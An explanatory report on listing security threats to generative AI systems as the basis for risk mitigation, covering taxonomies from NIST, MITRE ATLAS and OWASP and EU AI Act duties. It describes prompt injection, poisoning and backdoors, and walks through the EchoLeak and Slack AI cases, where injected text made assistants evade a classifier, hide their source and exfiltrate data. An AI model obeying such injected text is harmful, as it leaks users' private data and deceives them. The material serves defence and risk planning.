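# Identifying security threats to generative AI as the basis for planning risk mitigation

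## What is a threat to generative AI, and what is a threat inventory?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content resembling the data it learned from. Businesses build it into search tools, programming aids and customer service, and often let it read private records, send messages or change files. A threat to a generative AI system is a way someone or something could harm the system or cause harm through it. For example, a stranger might get a chatbot to disclose a customer's address, or a supplier might deliver a model that somebody has tampered with. A threat inventory is one organisation's list of the threats to the systems it runs. The organisation uses this list to plan its protections.

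### The parts of a generative AI system

A furniture retailer might use another organisation's large language model, a program that generates text, to answer customer email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that several organisations often share the work of collecting data, training a generative model and building an application on it. The retailer depends on outside models, datasets, software and services, which make up its supply chain, and it can inspect very little of them.

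The first stage of training is pre-training, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Much of that text is scraped from the public web, so anyone who can publish there has some chance of influencing what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues explain that some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so a person who buys one of the listed domains can replace the old page with new content.

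The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. The developer uses example answers and human ratings to make the model helpful and to teach it to refuse certain requests. The retailer may then fine-tune the model again on its own past correspondence, half of it written by customers, so that replies sound like the company's.

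At deployment, the retailer gives the assistant a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions hidden from customers. It might set a polite tone, cap refunds at €50 and forbid discussing other people's orders. Outsiders cannot edit the system prompt, but the model receives it in the same context as the customer's email. The context is all the text and other input that a model reads when producing an answer. A customer can therefore write instructions that conflict with the system prompt, or try to get the model to repeat it.

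The context also holds documents that the customer never sent. Before the model answers a question about a wobbly table, the software searches the retailer's files and adds the closest matches, such as the product page, the returns policy, the order record and earlier emails on the same subject. Engineers call this retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can write to those files can therefore add text to the model's context, including the manufacturer who supplies product descriptions and the customer who leaves a review. A sentence planted in a review could stay there for months until somebody asks about that table and the software retrieves it.

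The retailer has also connected tools that let the model look up an order, change a delivery address, issue a refund or send a reply. These tools make the model an agent, because its output now causes actions. Outsiders cannot operate the tools directly, but the model's output selects the tool and fills in the details, so an outsider who can influence the output can control what the tool does. The tool's results are then added to the context as more text. If a tool fetches a courier's tracking notes, for example, the model also reads text that the courier wrote.

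Finally, there is the assistant's output, most of which goes to the customer, so an attacker who writes to the assistant also receives its replies. Some output may go elsewhere, perhaps onto a staff web page or into a database command. If the receiving software displays or runs it unchecked, text that an attacker elicited can do damage in a system the attacker never accessed directly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue that giving a model tools changes the problem more than improving its text does, because the model can then complete a harmful action before a human reviewer steps in. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could control, and a way of communicating with the outside. An email assistant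 has all three by design, since its job is to read strangers' mail, look up their orders and write back.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older business software mostly keeps commands separate from the data they act on. A shop's website, for example, might use a database command that finds the customer with a given name. Programmers once pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into the command, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, could make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this flaw, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

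A language model in its usual form has no such separation. The software joins the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the email and the reply so far into a single sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ, and the model calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

That expression does not enforce any difference between the retailer's words and a stranger's. Developers can insert labels to show where the email begins and train the model to give the system prompt priority. But the labels are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that may fail on an unusual input. Willison adds that models do not behave identically every time, so a defence that worked in one trial may fail in the next.

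Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix. They all agree that the cause is the mixing of data with instructions. David C has the better case on the remedy, because detecting suspicious text, marking it as data and training the model to discount it all lower the odds of a successful attack without enforcing a boundary between the two. He would have designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with powers that a less privileged person can trick it into using. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

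Three kinds of attack come up constantly in the literature.

Prompt injection is input that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. It is indirect when an attacker hides the input in content the model reads. For example, a job applicant might put an instruction in invisible text in a CV so that a recruiter's software approves the CV.

Poisoning is tampering with training data or a model so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. It can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in an email.

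Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it many times. A competitor of the furniture retailer might send thousands of enquiries and train a cheaper assistant on the replies.

An attack by email could be classed as either direct or indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "direct" for attacks by a system's primary user, and the customer is the closest the assistant has to one. David C calls an attack indirect when someone without direct access to the system writes text that the system later processes, which also describes a hostile email well. The retailer's inability to choose who writes matters more than the label.

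### Threat, vulnerability, risk and control

Security staff use these words loosely, and official definitions do not always help. NIST's glossary entry for *threat* lists more than twenty wordings from different publications. Most describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through unauthorised access, denial of service, or the destruction, disclosure or modification of information. One defines a threat as the likelihood of a harmful event, which nearly everyone else would count as part of risk.

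Suppose a stranger emails the furniture retailer about a late delivery. The stranger also instructs the assistant to include another customer's order details in its reply, using white text on a white background that the model can read but a person cannot see. The threat is that a stranger could obtain a customer's private details this way, whether or not anyone has tried it.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that a threat can exploit. ND-ISAC, a group through which US defence companies share security information, quotes a NIST definition that also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. The retailer has two vulnerabilities. The model cannot reliably distinguish the stranger's instructions from the company's, and the lookup tool returns any order the model requests, regardless of whom the model is acting for.

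Risk combines how likely a threat is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be. NIST's glossary entry for *risk* mostly defines it as "a function of" impact and likelihood, but does not specify the function. The simplest choice is to multiply them. With invented figures, if the retailer expects one such leak every four years at a cost of €80,000, the expected loss is €20,000 a year. Expected loss makes threats easy to compare, but it can give frequent small losses the same score as a rare loss that would close the business, and a sensible manager would treat those differently.

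A control is a measure that makes a harmful event rarer or less costly. The retailer could change the lookup tool so that it returns only orders belonging to the verified sender of the email. This follows a rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing content from a party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. If leaks then happened once every twenty years, the expected loss would fall to €4,000 a year.

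The control removes one vulnerability, so the model has less to give away, but it is as easy to mislead as before. NIST's wording for a countermeasure, which the *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* gives as a synonym for control, covers only measures that "reduce the vulnerability" of a system. This is a little narrow for generative AI, where much of the useful work is limiting the damage from a weakness that nobody knows how to remove.

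### Four lists that are easy to confuse

An organisation that takes threat identification seriously works with several lists, written by different people for different purposes. People often call any of them a "risk list".

| List | Who writes it | What a line in it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems in use | The retailer | Email assistant: outside model, reads order records, can issue refunds up to €50 |
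| Public catalogue | A standards or security body | Prompt injection |
| Threat inventory | The retailer | A stranger's email makes the assistant disclose another customer's order |
| Risk register | The retailer | The same threat, with likelihood medium and harm high; owner, head of customer service; decision, restrict order lookup |

The list of systems has to come early, because people can't identify threats to software they have forgotten they run. It should also be broader than most people's first attempt. According to the National Law Review, NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity counts any system that uses AI capabilities as an AI system, including applications and infrastructure that merely incorporate AI. The retailer's list would then include both the email assistant that everyone knows about and the accounting package whose vendor added a summarising feature last spring.

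A catalogue is a published list of threats meant for many organisations. The best known come from NIST, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Catalogues change with the technology. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2025 taxonomy on 9 November that focuses on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition used "AI". No catalogue can cover the retailer's own circumstances. A manager who copies OWASP's headings into a spreadsheet still has no threat inventory, because the spreadsheet doesn't include the refund tool or who can write product reviews.

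The risk register adds a rating, an owner and a decision to each threat in the inventory. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide (Witte, 2026), recommends feeding technology risk registers into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior managers see these risks in the context of the organisation's wider objectives. The inventory is poorly suited to senior managers because it is meant for the people who run the assistant, who need to know exactly how an attack would move through it.

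### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and plain malfunction

Newspapers use "AI threat" both for attacks on AI systems, such as the one by the stranger with the white lettering, and for attacks that use AI against something else, such as when a criminal has a model write a convincing invoice and sends it to the retailer's accountant. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released in December 2025, treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work, alongside the use of AI in defence. The fake invoice belongs in the retailer's general security planning because it would reach the accountant even if the retailer had never bought an assistant.

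Attacks that use AI matter to an inventory of threats to AI when they make those threats easier to carry out. An attacker can generate thousands of differently worded emails at little cost and send them to the assistant, each as a new attempt. An attacker can also automate the search for wording that works. Vassilev and colleagues describe a setup where one model writes attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the results. The attacker only needs to be able to query each model.

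How much this changes the inventory is less certain. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), an article on research released around that summer's Black Hat security conference, reports that AI is adding speed and scale to attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face. That research covers cyber attacks in general, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on language models. If the pattern carries over, attackers' use of AI will more often make a listed threat more likely than add a new one.

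The assistant can also malfunction without an attacker. It might invent a returns policy, or send one customer another's order details because the search fetched the wrong record. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their taxonomy, but NIST's general vocabulary is wider and defines *threat source* to include a situation that "may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". Both approaches are reasonable. The cause makes no difference to the customer whose address leaked, and restricting the lookup tool to the sender's own orders would have prevented both the accident and the attack.

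The two still need separate entries because the likelihood of an accident does not predict the likelihood of an attack. The retailer can estimate an accident rate by running the assistant on a large sample of ordinary email, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 messages may be tolerable. But an attacker who discovers the message that triggers the fault can send it every day, however rare it is in ordinary email.

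## Why list the threats before planning how to reduce risk?

The furniture retailer cannot adopt every control that would make its email assistant safer, because each one costs money or slows down replies. It could restrict the order lookup, have a person approve each refund, check suppliers' product descriptions before they enter the files, or test the outside model after every update. A mitigation plan is therefore largely a decision about which risks justify the expense or delay.

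To decide, the retailer has to compare the risks, but nobody can estimate the likelihood and harm of "prompt injection" in general. An injection that gets a stranger one undeserved refund costs the retailer €50 at most, while one that makes the assistant disclose order histories could cost over a thousand times as much. The retailer therefore needs a scenario, which is a short account of who acts, by what route and with what result. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) turns the broad heading "Misuse" into a scenario where an outsider uses prompt injection through a programming interface, before estimating a frequency and a loss. Huwyler argues that sound quantitative risk assessment for AI requires first having a comprehensive taxonomy of such scenarios.

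Companies that build the most advanced models often choose safeguards by capability threshold, applying stricter protections once a model performs well enough at a dangerous task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that these protections then become harder to justify and adjust, because the company no longer ties them to a concrete account of how harm would occur. The paper contrasts this with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work towards that limit only after they have identified the failures that would bring the aircraft down.

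A scenario starts from a threat that somebody has named. If L is the list of threats and B is the budget, the planner chooses an amount xᵢ to spend on each threat i, with the amounts adding up to no more than B, so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ(xᵢ) · hᵢ, summed over every i in L

Here pᵢ(xᵢ) is the number of times a year the planner expects the threat to cause harm after that spending, and hᵢ is the cost each time it does. A threat outside L does not appear in the sum, so it gets no money however large its p and h are.

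Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer lists two threats: disclosure of order details, with an expected loss of €20,000 a year, and undeserved refunds, with an expected loss of €6,000. It misses a third, worth €15,000, in which text hidden in a supplier's product description makes the assistant give customers false payment details. Staff will report a total exposure of €26,000 instead of €41,000, and they will spend money on preventing undeserved refunds before they address the larger threat they missed. The plan will not look wrong, because its figures add up. A manager may also decide to spend nothing on a listed threat, but the risk register then shows who made that decision, and a colleague can object.

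A company may still be partly protected, by luck, against a threat it didn't list, since a control bought for one purpose often helps with another. The argument for listing threats first is also based on how plans work, and it would be stronger with a comparison of losses between companies that list their threats first and companies that don't.

### Where the standards put identification

ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, uses the same order of steps. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation first establishes the scope, the context and its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats the ones it cannot accept. ISO defines identification as "finding, recognising and describing risks", including their sources, causes and possible consequences. Identification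 comes before any rating, so the result is close to a threat inventory, even though ISO calls the entries risks.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions named Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Mapping establishes a system's context and identifies the risks there, which the organisation can then measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, requires a risk assessment under clause 6.1. Huwyler complains that both leave the method to the organisation. A company that follows either one must therefore still work out how to find its threats.

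The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also begins with identification. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarises the report's four components as identification, analysis, mitigation and governance. According to Zhang, companies and research institutions identify risks mainly through risk taxonomies and threat modelling, which means working through a system's design to find the threats that apply to it. The IISD, a research institute that reports on international policy, also names threat modelling among the practices the report highlights.

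This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because ISO's guidance on AI risk follows the structure of ISO 31000 and much of the newer work borrows from the same tradition. The standards also put some decisions before identification, since an organisation can't make a useful list until it has settled which systems it is examining and what it would count as unacceptable.

### What European law requires, and from when

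Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to identify risks before adopting measures to reduce them. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any others found through monitoring after sale. It must also adopt measures "designed to address the risks identified pursuant to point (a)", which is the identification step. A later paragraph also covers risks found through monitoring, but in both places the provider's duty is to act on risks that somebody has identified.

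A list that satisfied Article 9 could still be too short for security planning. If a competitor copied a recruitment model through model extraction, the developer would lose money, but the copying might not harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The developer should list that threat even if Article 9 doesn't require it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(5) requires the technical solutions for a high-risk system to include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not name prompt injection. A hostile instruction hidden in a CV would probably still fall under the article's general requirement for resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. But a provider who listed only the named attacks would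 miss prompt injection, one of the main threats to any product built on a language model.

Neither article applies yet. EU legislators postponed both in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were behind schedule. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

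The duties that apply now fall mainly on companies that build general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that build the most advanced models have extra duties concerning "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm). *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) gives examples that include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

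A code of practice gives these companies a detailed way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part. A signatory must start by "compiling a list of risks" that could stem from the model, drawing on incident records, monitoring and information from the AI Office. It must then write scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies, estimate probability and severity, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company adds safeguards and goes back to identifying risks. Every signatory must also consider certain risks specified in the code, even if its own search doesn't find them.

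The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, and its safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of companies. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that five to fifteen companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. According to the objectives on the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* page, following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal obligations.

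Complying with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 also depends on foreseeing misuse. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider who never intended such use can still break the law if the outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals in the July regulation, adequate safeguards take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them. A company offering an image generator would struggle to show that it had considered such attempts without some record of the misuse it expected.

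| Duty | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | In application since 2 August 2025; AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Guard against foreseeable generation of the banned images | Providers of systems that could produce them | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
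| Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems built into regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The retailer's email assistant probably isn't high-risk, so Article 9 of the Act doesn't require the retailer to list threats to the assistant, now or in 2027. The retailer's reasons for listing them are mostly commercial, but they also include its ordinary duties to protect customers' data.

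### One name for the same event

A list of threats also helps people with different jobs talk about the same event. Suppose a stranger's email makes the retailer's assistant disclose another customer's order. An engineer might call this an indirect prompt injection, a lawyer a personal data breach, and a board member a reason for customers to leave. They might not realise they are discussing the same problem. If the threat has a number in the inventory, they can all refer to it when the engineer proposes a control, the lawyer checks the notification rules and the board decides how much to spend.

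Huwyler calls the problem a "language barrier" between technical teams and the people responsible for law and compliance. His paper gives the example of model inversion, an attack that reconstructs private information from a model's behaviour. Security staff class it as a privacy breach, but for the company it means fines and damage to its reputation. To connect the two views, Huwyler assigns every group of threats to one or more kinds of business loss. The language barrier is plausible, though Huwyler mostly asserts it and offers little measurement of it.

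Shared names also help people outside a single company. Cisco, whose staff helped write NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, says the revision added an index of techniques partly so other documents could refer to them. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author, says taxonomies "organize our understanding of attack methods, capabilities, and objectives" and improve communication in a fast-moving field.

Zhang makes a related argument about testing. Two laboratories may both report that a model gives attackers little help, even though one assumed an amateur and the other a well-funded team with months to spare. Zhang proposes describing the attacker before the test by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang writes about the misuse of openly released models for weapons and cyber attacks, but the retailer has the same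 problem when a supplier advertises a model as "resistant to prompt injection". The retailer can learn little from that claim until the supplier explains whose attempts the model resisted.

### Do lists turn into checklists?

A list of threats can lead people to treat each one as solved once it is ticked off. Someone at the retailer might write "prompt injection: filter installed", and an auditor who sees a full column might look no further, although a filter only lowers the odds of a successful attack. Huwyler encourages this a little by offering the taxonomy to auditors as a definitive "Audit Checklist" for completeness.

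Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports nearly the opposite problem. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise", and it suggests using MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques to help with threat modelling. Both accounts could be right, because a team can tick off the headings of a borrowed list as mechanically as a team with no list ticks the boxes on a customer's questionnaire.

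A vague entry is easier to tick off without checking than a specific one. "Prompt injection" gives no particular attack to try, whereas "A stranger's email makes the assistant disclose another customer's order" describes one that someone can test by sending such an email. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register also record the scope, the assumptions, the method of identification and each change between versions. A reader can then tell whether anyone has reviewed an entry since, for example, the assistant gained its refund tool.

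That answers the objection for a company that wants to know its threats. It is a weaker answer for one that mainly wants to satisfy an auditor, because people can fill in assumptions and version numbers mechanically too. Article 9 at least requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the most suitable measures, so a provider can't comply through paperwork alone.

### The threats nobody thought of

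No list is complete, and NIST does not present its taxonomy of attacks as exhaustive. NIST had to expand its coverage of attacks on generative AI in the 2025 edition, and went on to cover agents in the 2026 draft. Ziosi and colleagues repeat Koessler and Schuett's earlier warning that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness. This may be the most serious of the usual objections, since a manager who believes the list is complete could stop looking for other threats.

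Records of past incidents fill only some of the gaps. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that the reported events may be those that attracted the most public attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the worst. The databases also cannot include attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Ziosi and colleagues also find that many safety frameworks from companies that build advanced models concentrate on what a model can do. These frameworks cover less systematically the tools, access and settings that surround the model in use, which are what the retailer adds.

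Making the categories broader doesn't help much. Huwyler sorted all 133 incidents in a 2025 sample into nine categories, but 81 of the incidents fell under Misuse, which is broad enough to include prompt injection, deepfakes and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Most future attacks will fit into a category that wide, but it won't help anyone anticipate them.

Still, the objection is an argument for a longer and better-maintained list. The retailer that has listed two of its three threats can direct money to those two, which it could not do without a list. Legislators have also allowed for incomplete lists. Article 9 covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but it requires the provider to evaluate others that appear after sale. Signatories of the code must run open-ended tests to find unexpected behaviour in their models, and must leave a safety margin for errors in their own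 assessment when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

A smaller company can do something similar by holding back part of its budget. If a quarter of last year's incidents matched nothing on the retailer's list at the time, spending the whole budget on listed threats is hard to justify. Logs, backups and a quick way to switch the assistant off are sensible uses for the money held back, because they help with attacks nobody predicted.

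### Can a system survive attacks that nobody listed?

Some security writers would go further and put most of the effort into containment, meaning design that limits the damage from a successful attack. OWASP (2026) urges developers to build systems that survive attacks of any kind. There is a good technical reason for this approach. *Securing Generative AI Systems* (2026) connects published attack techniques to the layers of a generative AI system and concludes that many of the risks are structural, so nobody can remove them by changing a setting. That limits the value of perimeter defences and written policies. Cataloguing the wording of attacks also looks like wasted work if attackers can always find new wording.

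The restriction on the retailer's order lookup partly supports the argument. It blocks every injection that tries to get another customer's order through the tool, including ones nobody has invented yet. The engineer who made the change did not need a list of phrasings or even techniques.

But the engineer did need to know that other customers' orders were worth protecting, that the lookup tool could reach them and that strangers could write to the assistant. The same restriction does not prevent undeserved refunds or stop the product description that sends honest customers false payment details. An employee with direct access to the database can bypass the assistant. Each of these threats needs a different barrier, and the retailer will only build barriers against losses that somebody has described.

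The European code similarly requires model developers who sign it to define a "Security Goal" before choosing security measures. The goal must specify which attackers the measures should stop, including outsiders and insiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives indirect support in its discussion of the resilience of whole societies, which it presents as a complement to organisations' own risk management. It concludes that targeted measures are difficult to design without a clear understanding of which risks are most likely or consequential.

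Designers can contain an attack without knowing how it will work, but they need to know what harm to contain and who might cause it. A retailer that relies on containment can therefore record fewer variations of an attack in its threat inventory and more about what the assistant can reach, who can influence it and which losses would be most damaging. It could also make the assistant almost harmless by removing its access to orders, refunds and outgoing mail, but customers would then have to ask someone else about their deliveries.

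## By what principles are threats sorted into categories?

The furniture retailer can build its threat inventory from public catalogues, which already describe most of the attacks its email assistant is likely to face. But the catalogues group attacks differently. NIST groups them mainly by the attacker's goal, MITRE by the steps the attacker takes, and OWASP by the weakness in the application. Other schemes group them by the part of the system under attack. A manager who reads two catalogues can therefore easily enter one threat twice under different names. Classifying one real attack under each scheme shows the differences most clearly.

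### EchoLeak, a theft by email

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the email and files the employee can open. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal confidential information through Copilot by sending one email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning it worked even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public accounts, without having run it themselves.

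The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence. It contained instructions for Copilot, but the attacker worded them as a request to the employee, which got them past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected instructions.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant. Copilot then retrieved the email and added it to the context, alongside the company's internal documents. The email's instructions made the model pick out sensitive details from the context and write them into a web address in its answer. They also kept the model from mentioning the email, so the employee had no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer.

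Copilot's filter removed outside links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. Users would still have had to click a link, so the attacker had Copilot present the address as the location of an image. The program that displays Copilot's answers fetches images automatically, and the request for this one carried the stolen details in its address. The program would only load images from approved domains, so the researchers used an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request, and this service delivered the details to the attacker's server.

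Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim.

Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product, since the only known thefts were demonstrations and the method had precedents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main advance was removing the need for a click, which the 2024 attack required.

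### Sorting by the attacker's goal

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks along five axes: the type of AI system targeted, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control or access, and how much the attacker knows. The first axis separates generative AI from predictive AI, which covers systems such as image classifiers. The March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

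EchoLeak has a clear position on each axis. It targets a deployed generative system to obtain private information. The attacker can place text where the model will read it but cannot query Copilot, because only the company's staff can use it. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the product, including how its filters behave and which domains it trusts.

The taxonomy's main headings come from the third axis, the attacker's goal. Three are close to computer security's traditional aims of keeping information confidential, accurate and available. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. The index of generative attacks also has a class for the supply chain.

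| Class | What it covers | Attacks listed | Lists prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Other people can't get timely, reliable use of the system | 3 | Yes |
| Integrity | The system performs its task wrongly, in the way the attacker wants | 6 | Yes |
| Privacy | The attacker obtains restricted information | 9 | Yes |
| Misuse | The system produces output that its owner has tried to prevent | 1 | Yes |
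| Supply chain | The harm arrives in a component from outside | 1 | No |

Prompt injection appears in four of the five classes because an attacker can use much the same technique for four different purposes. A hostile email to the furniture retailer could tie up the assistant with an enormous task, make it give customers false payment details, extract somebody's order history, or get it to write a fraudulent letter. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection separately, in three of the classes.

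The classes are therefore not separate families of attack. The generative index has 20 entries but only 13 distinct attacks, because four attacks appear more than once. Even those 13 overlap, since the identifier for "training data attacks" labels a passage that covers both data poisoning and model poisoning, which have their own entries.

The supply chain class also breaks the principle of sorting by goal, because "supply chain" describes the route of an attack. Someone who tampers with a model before the retailer receives it still has a goal, perhaps to steal information or sabotage a competitor. Vassilev and colleagues name only the other four classes as goals in their text, and the index gives the supply chain class a single entry, model poisoning.

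Anyone who reads only the generative half of the index will miss model extraction, which is listed under predictive AI alone, although the text explains that the attack applies to generative systems too. The index may also change, because the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has carried a notice of an error on the index's first page since June 2025.

Sorting by goal is most useful for deciding how much a threat matters. A board member can understand "an outsider obtains private information" without knowing what a retrieved document is, and can estimate roughly what it would cost. But this sorting gives an engineer little help in deciding where to stop an attack. Describing EchoLeak as a privacy compromise by indirect prompt injection is accurate but omits the link filter, the image and the Teams service, each a point where Microsoft could have stopped it.

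### Sorting by the attacker's steps

ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created the catalogue because traditional security models, though still essential, don't fully capture the routes of attack that AI introduces. MITRE now updates it monthly.

The catalogue has three main kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as gaining a foothold or getting data out. A technique is a way of achieving it. A case study breaks a real incident or a researchers' demonstration into steps, each with a tactic and a technique.

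The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) had 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so security teams that use ATT&CK will recognise them. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one, for instance by training a copy to practise on.

A case study of Slack AI, an assistant in a workplace messaging service, shows how this works. A researcher wrote a message that Slack AI was likely to retrieve when an employee asked about a particular access key, a kind of password for software. MITRE classes this preparation as Resource Development. The researcher posted the message in a public channel, and Slack AI added it to its searchable store. MITRE calls this step Persistence because the text stays there. When the employee asked for the key, Slack AI followed the instructions in the message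 (Execution) and retrieved the key from the employee's private channels (Credential Access). It then displayed a link that would send the key to the researcher if the employee clicked it (Exfiltration).

MITRE added EchoLeak as a case study in June 2026 and classes the delivery of the email as Initial Access. Its treatment of similar attacks on Slack AI and Google's Gemini suggests it would class writing the email as Resource Development, Copilot following the instructions as Execution, Copilot gathering internal information as Collection, and the image request as Exfiltration. Getting past Microsoft's classifier looks like Defense Evasion, which MITRE defines as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software". Getting past the link filter and the list of approved domains fits that definition less well, since neither has to involve AI.

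Engineers can use a sequence like this to find where an attack is easiest to interrupt. In a theoretical comparison of defences, Reddy and Gujral conclude that a strict limit on where images may load from would have prevented the automatic theft, even if the model still followed the attacker's instructions. An engineer who had only the label "prompt injection" would probably have concentrated on the model.

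A technique can belong to several tactics, so this scheme has overlaps too. For example, MITRE's case studies include three attacks that fool a model with specially made input, each under a different tactic. Researchers got malicious network traffic past a detector (Defense Evasion), criminals beat a tax system's face recognition (Initial Access), and researchers made translation services produce vulgar or incomplete output (Impact). The overlap causes little confusion within a case study, because MITRE records the tactic beside each step, but anyone who adds up the techniques listed under each tactic will count some more than once.

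ATLAS is a poor guide to how serious a threat is. EchoLeak has the same steps whether the attacker obtains a lunch menu or the terms of a merger. ATLAS is also of little use for accidents. If the retailer's assistant retrieves the wrong record and sends it to a customer, there are no attacker's steps to list.

### Sorting by weaknesses in the application

OWASP publishes a list of ten security risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) issued the latest edition in August and describes it as a guide for developers, software architects and security staff. An SC Media article produced with the OWASP project lists the ten categories in order. The categories are of several different kinds, as the right-hand column below shows.

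| | Category | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | An attack |
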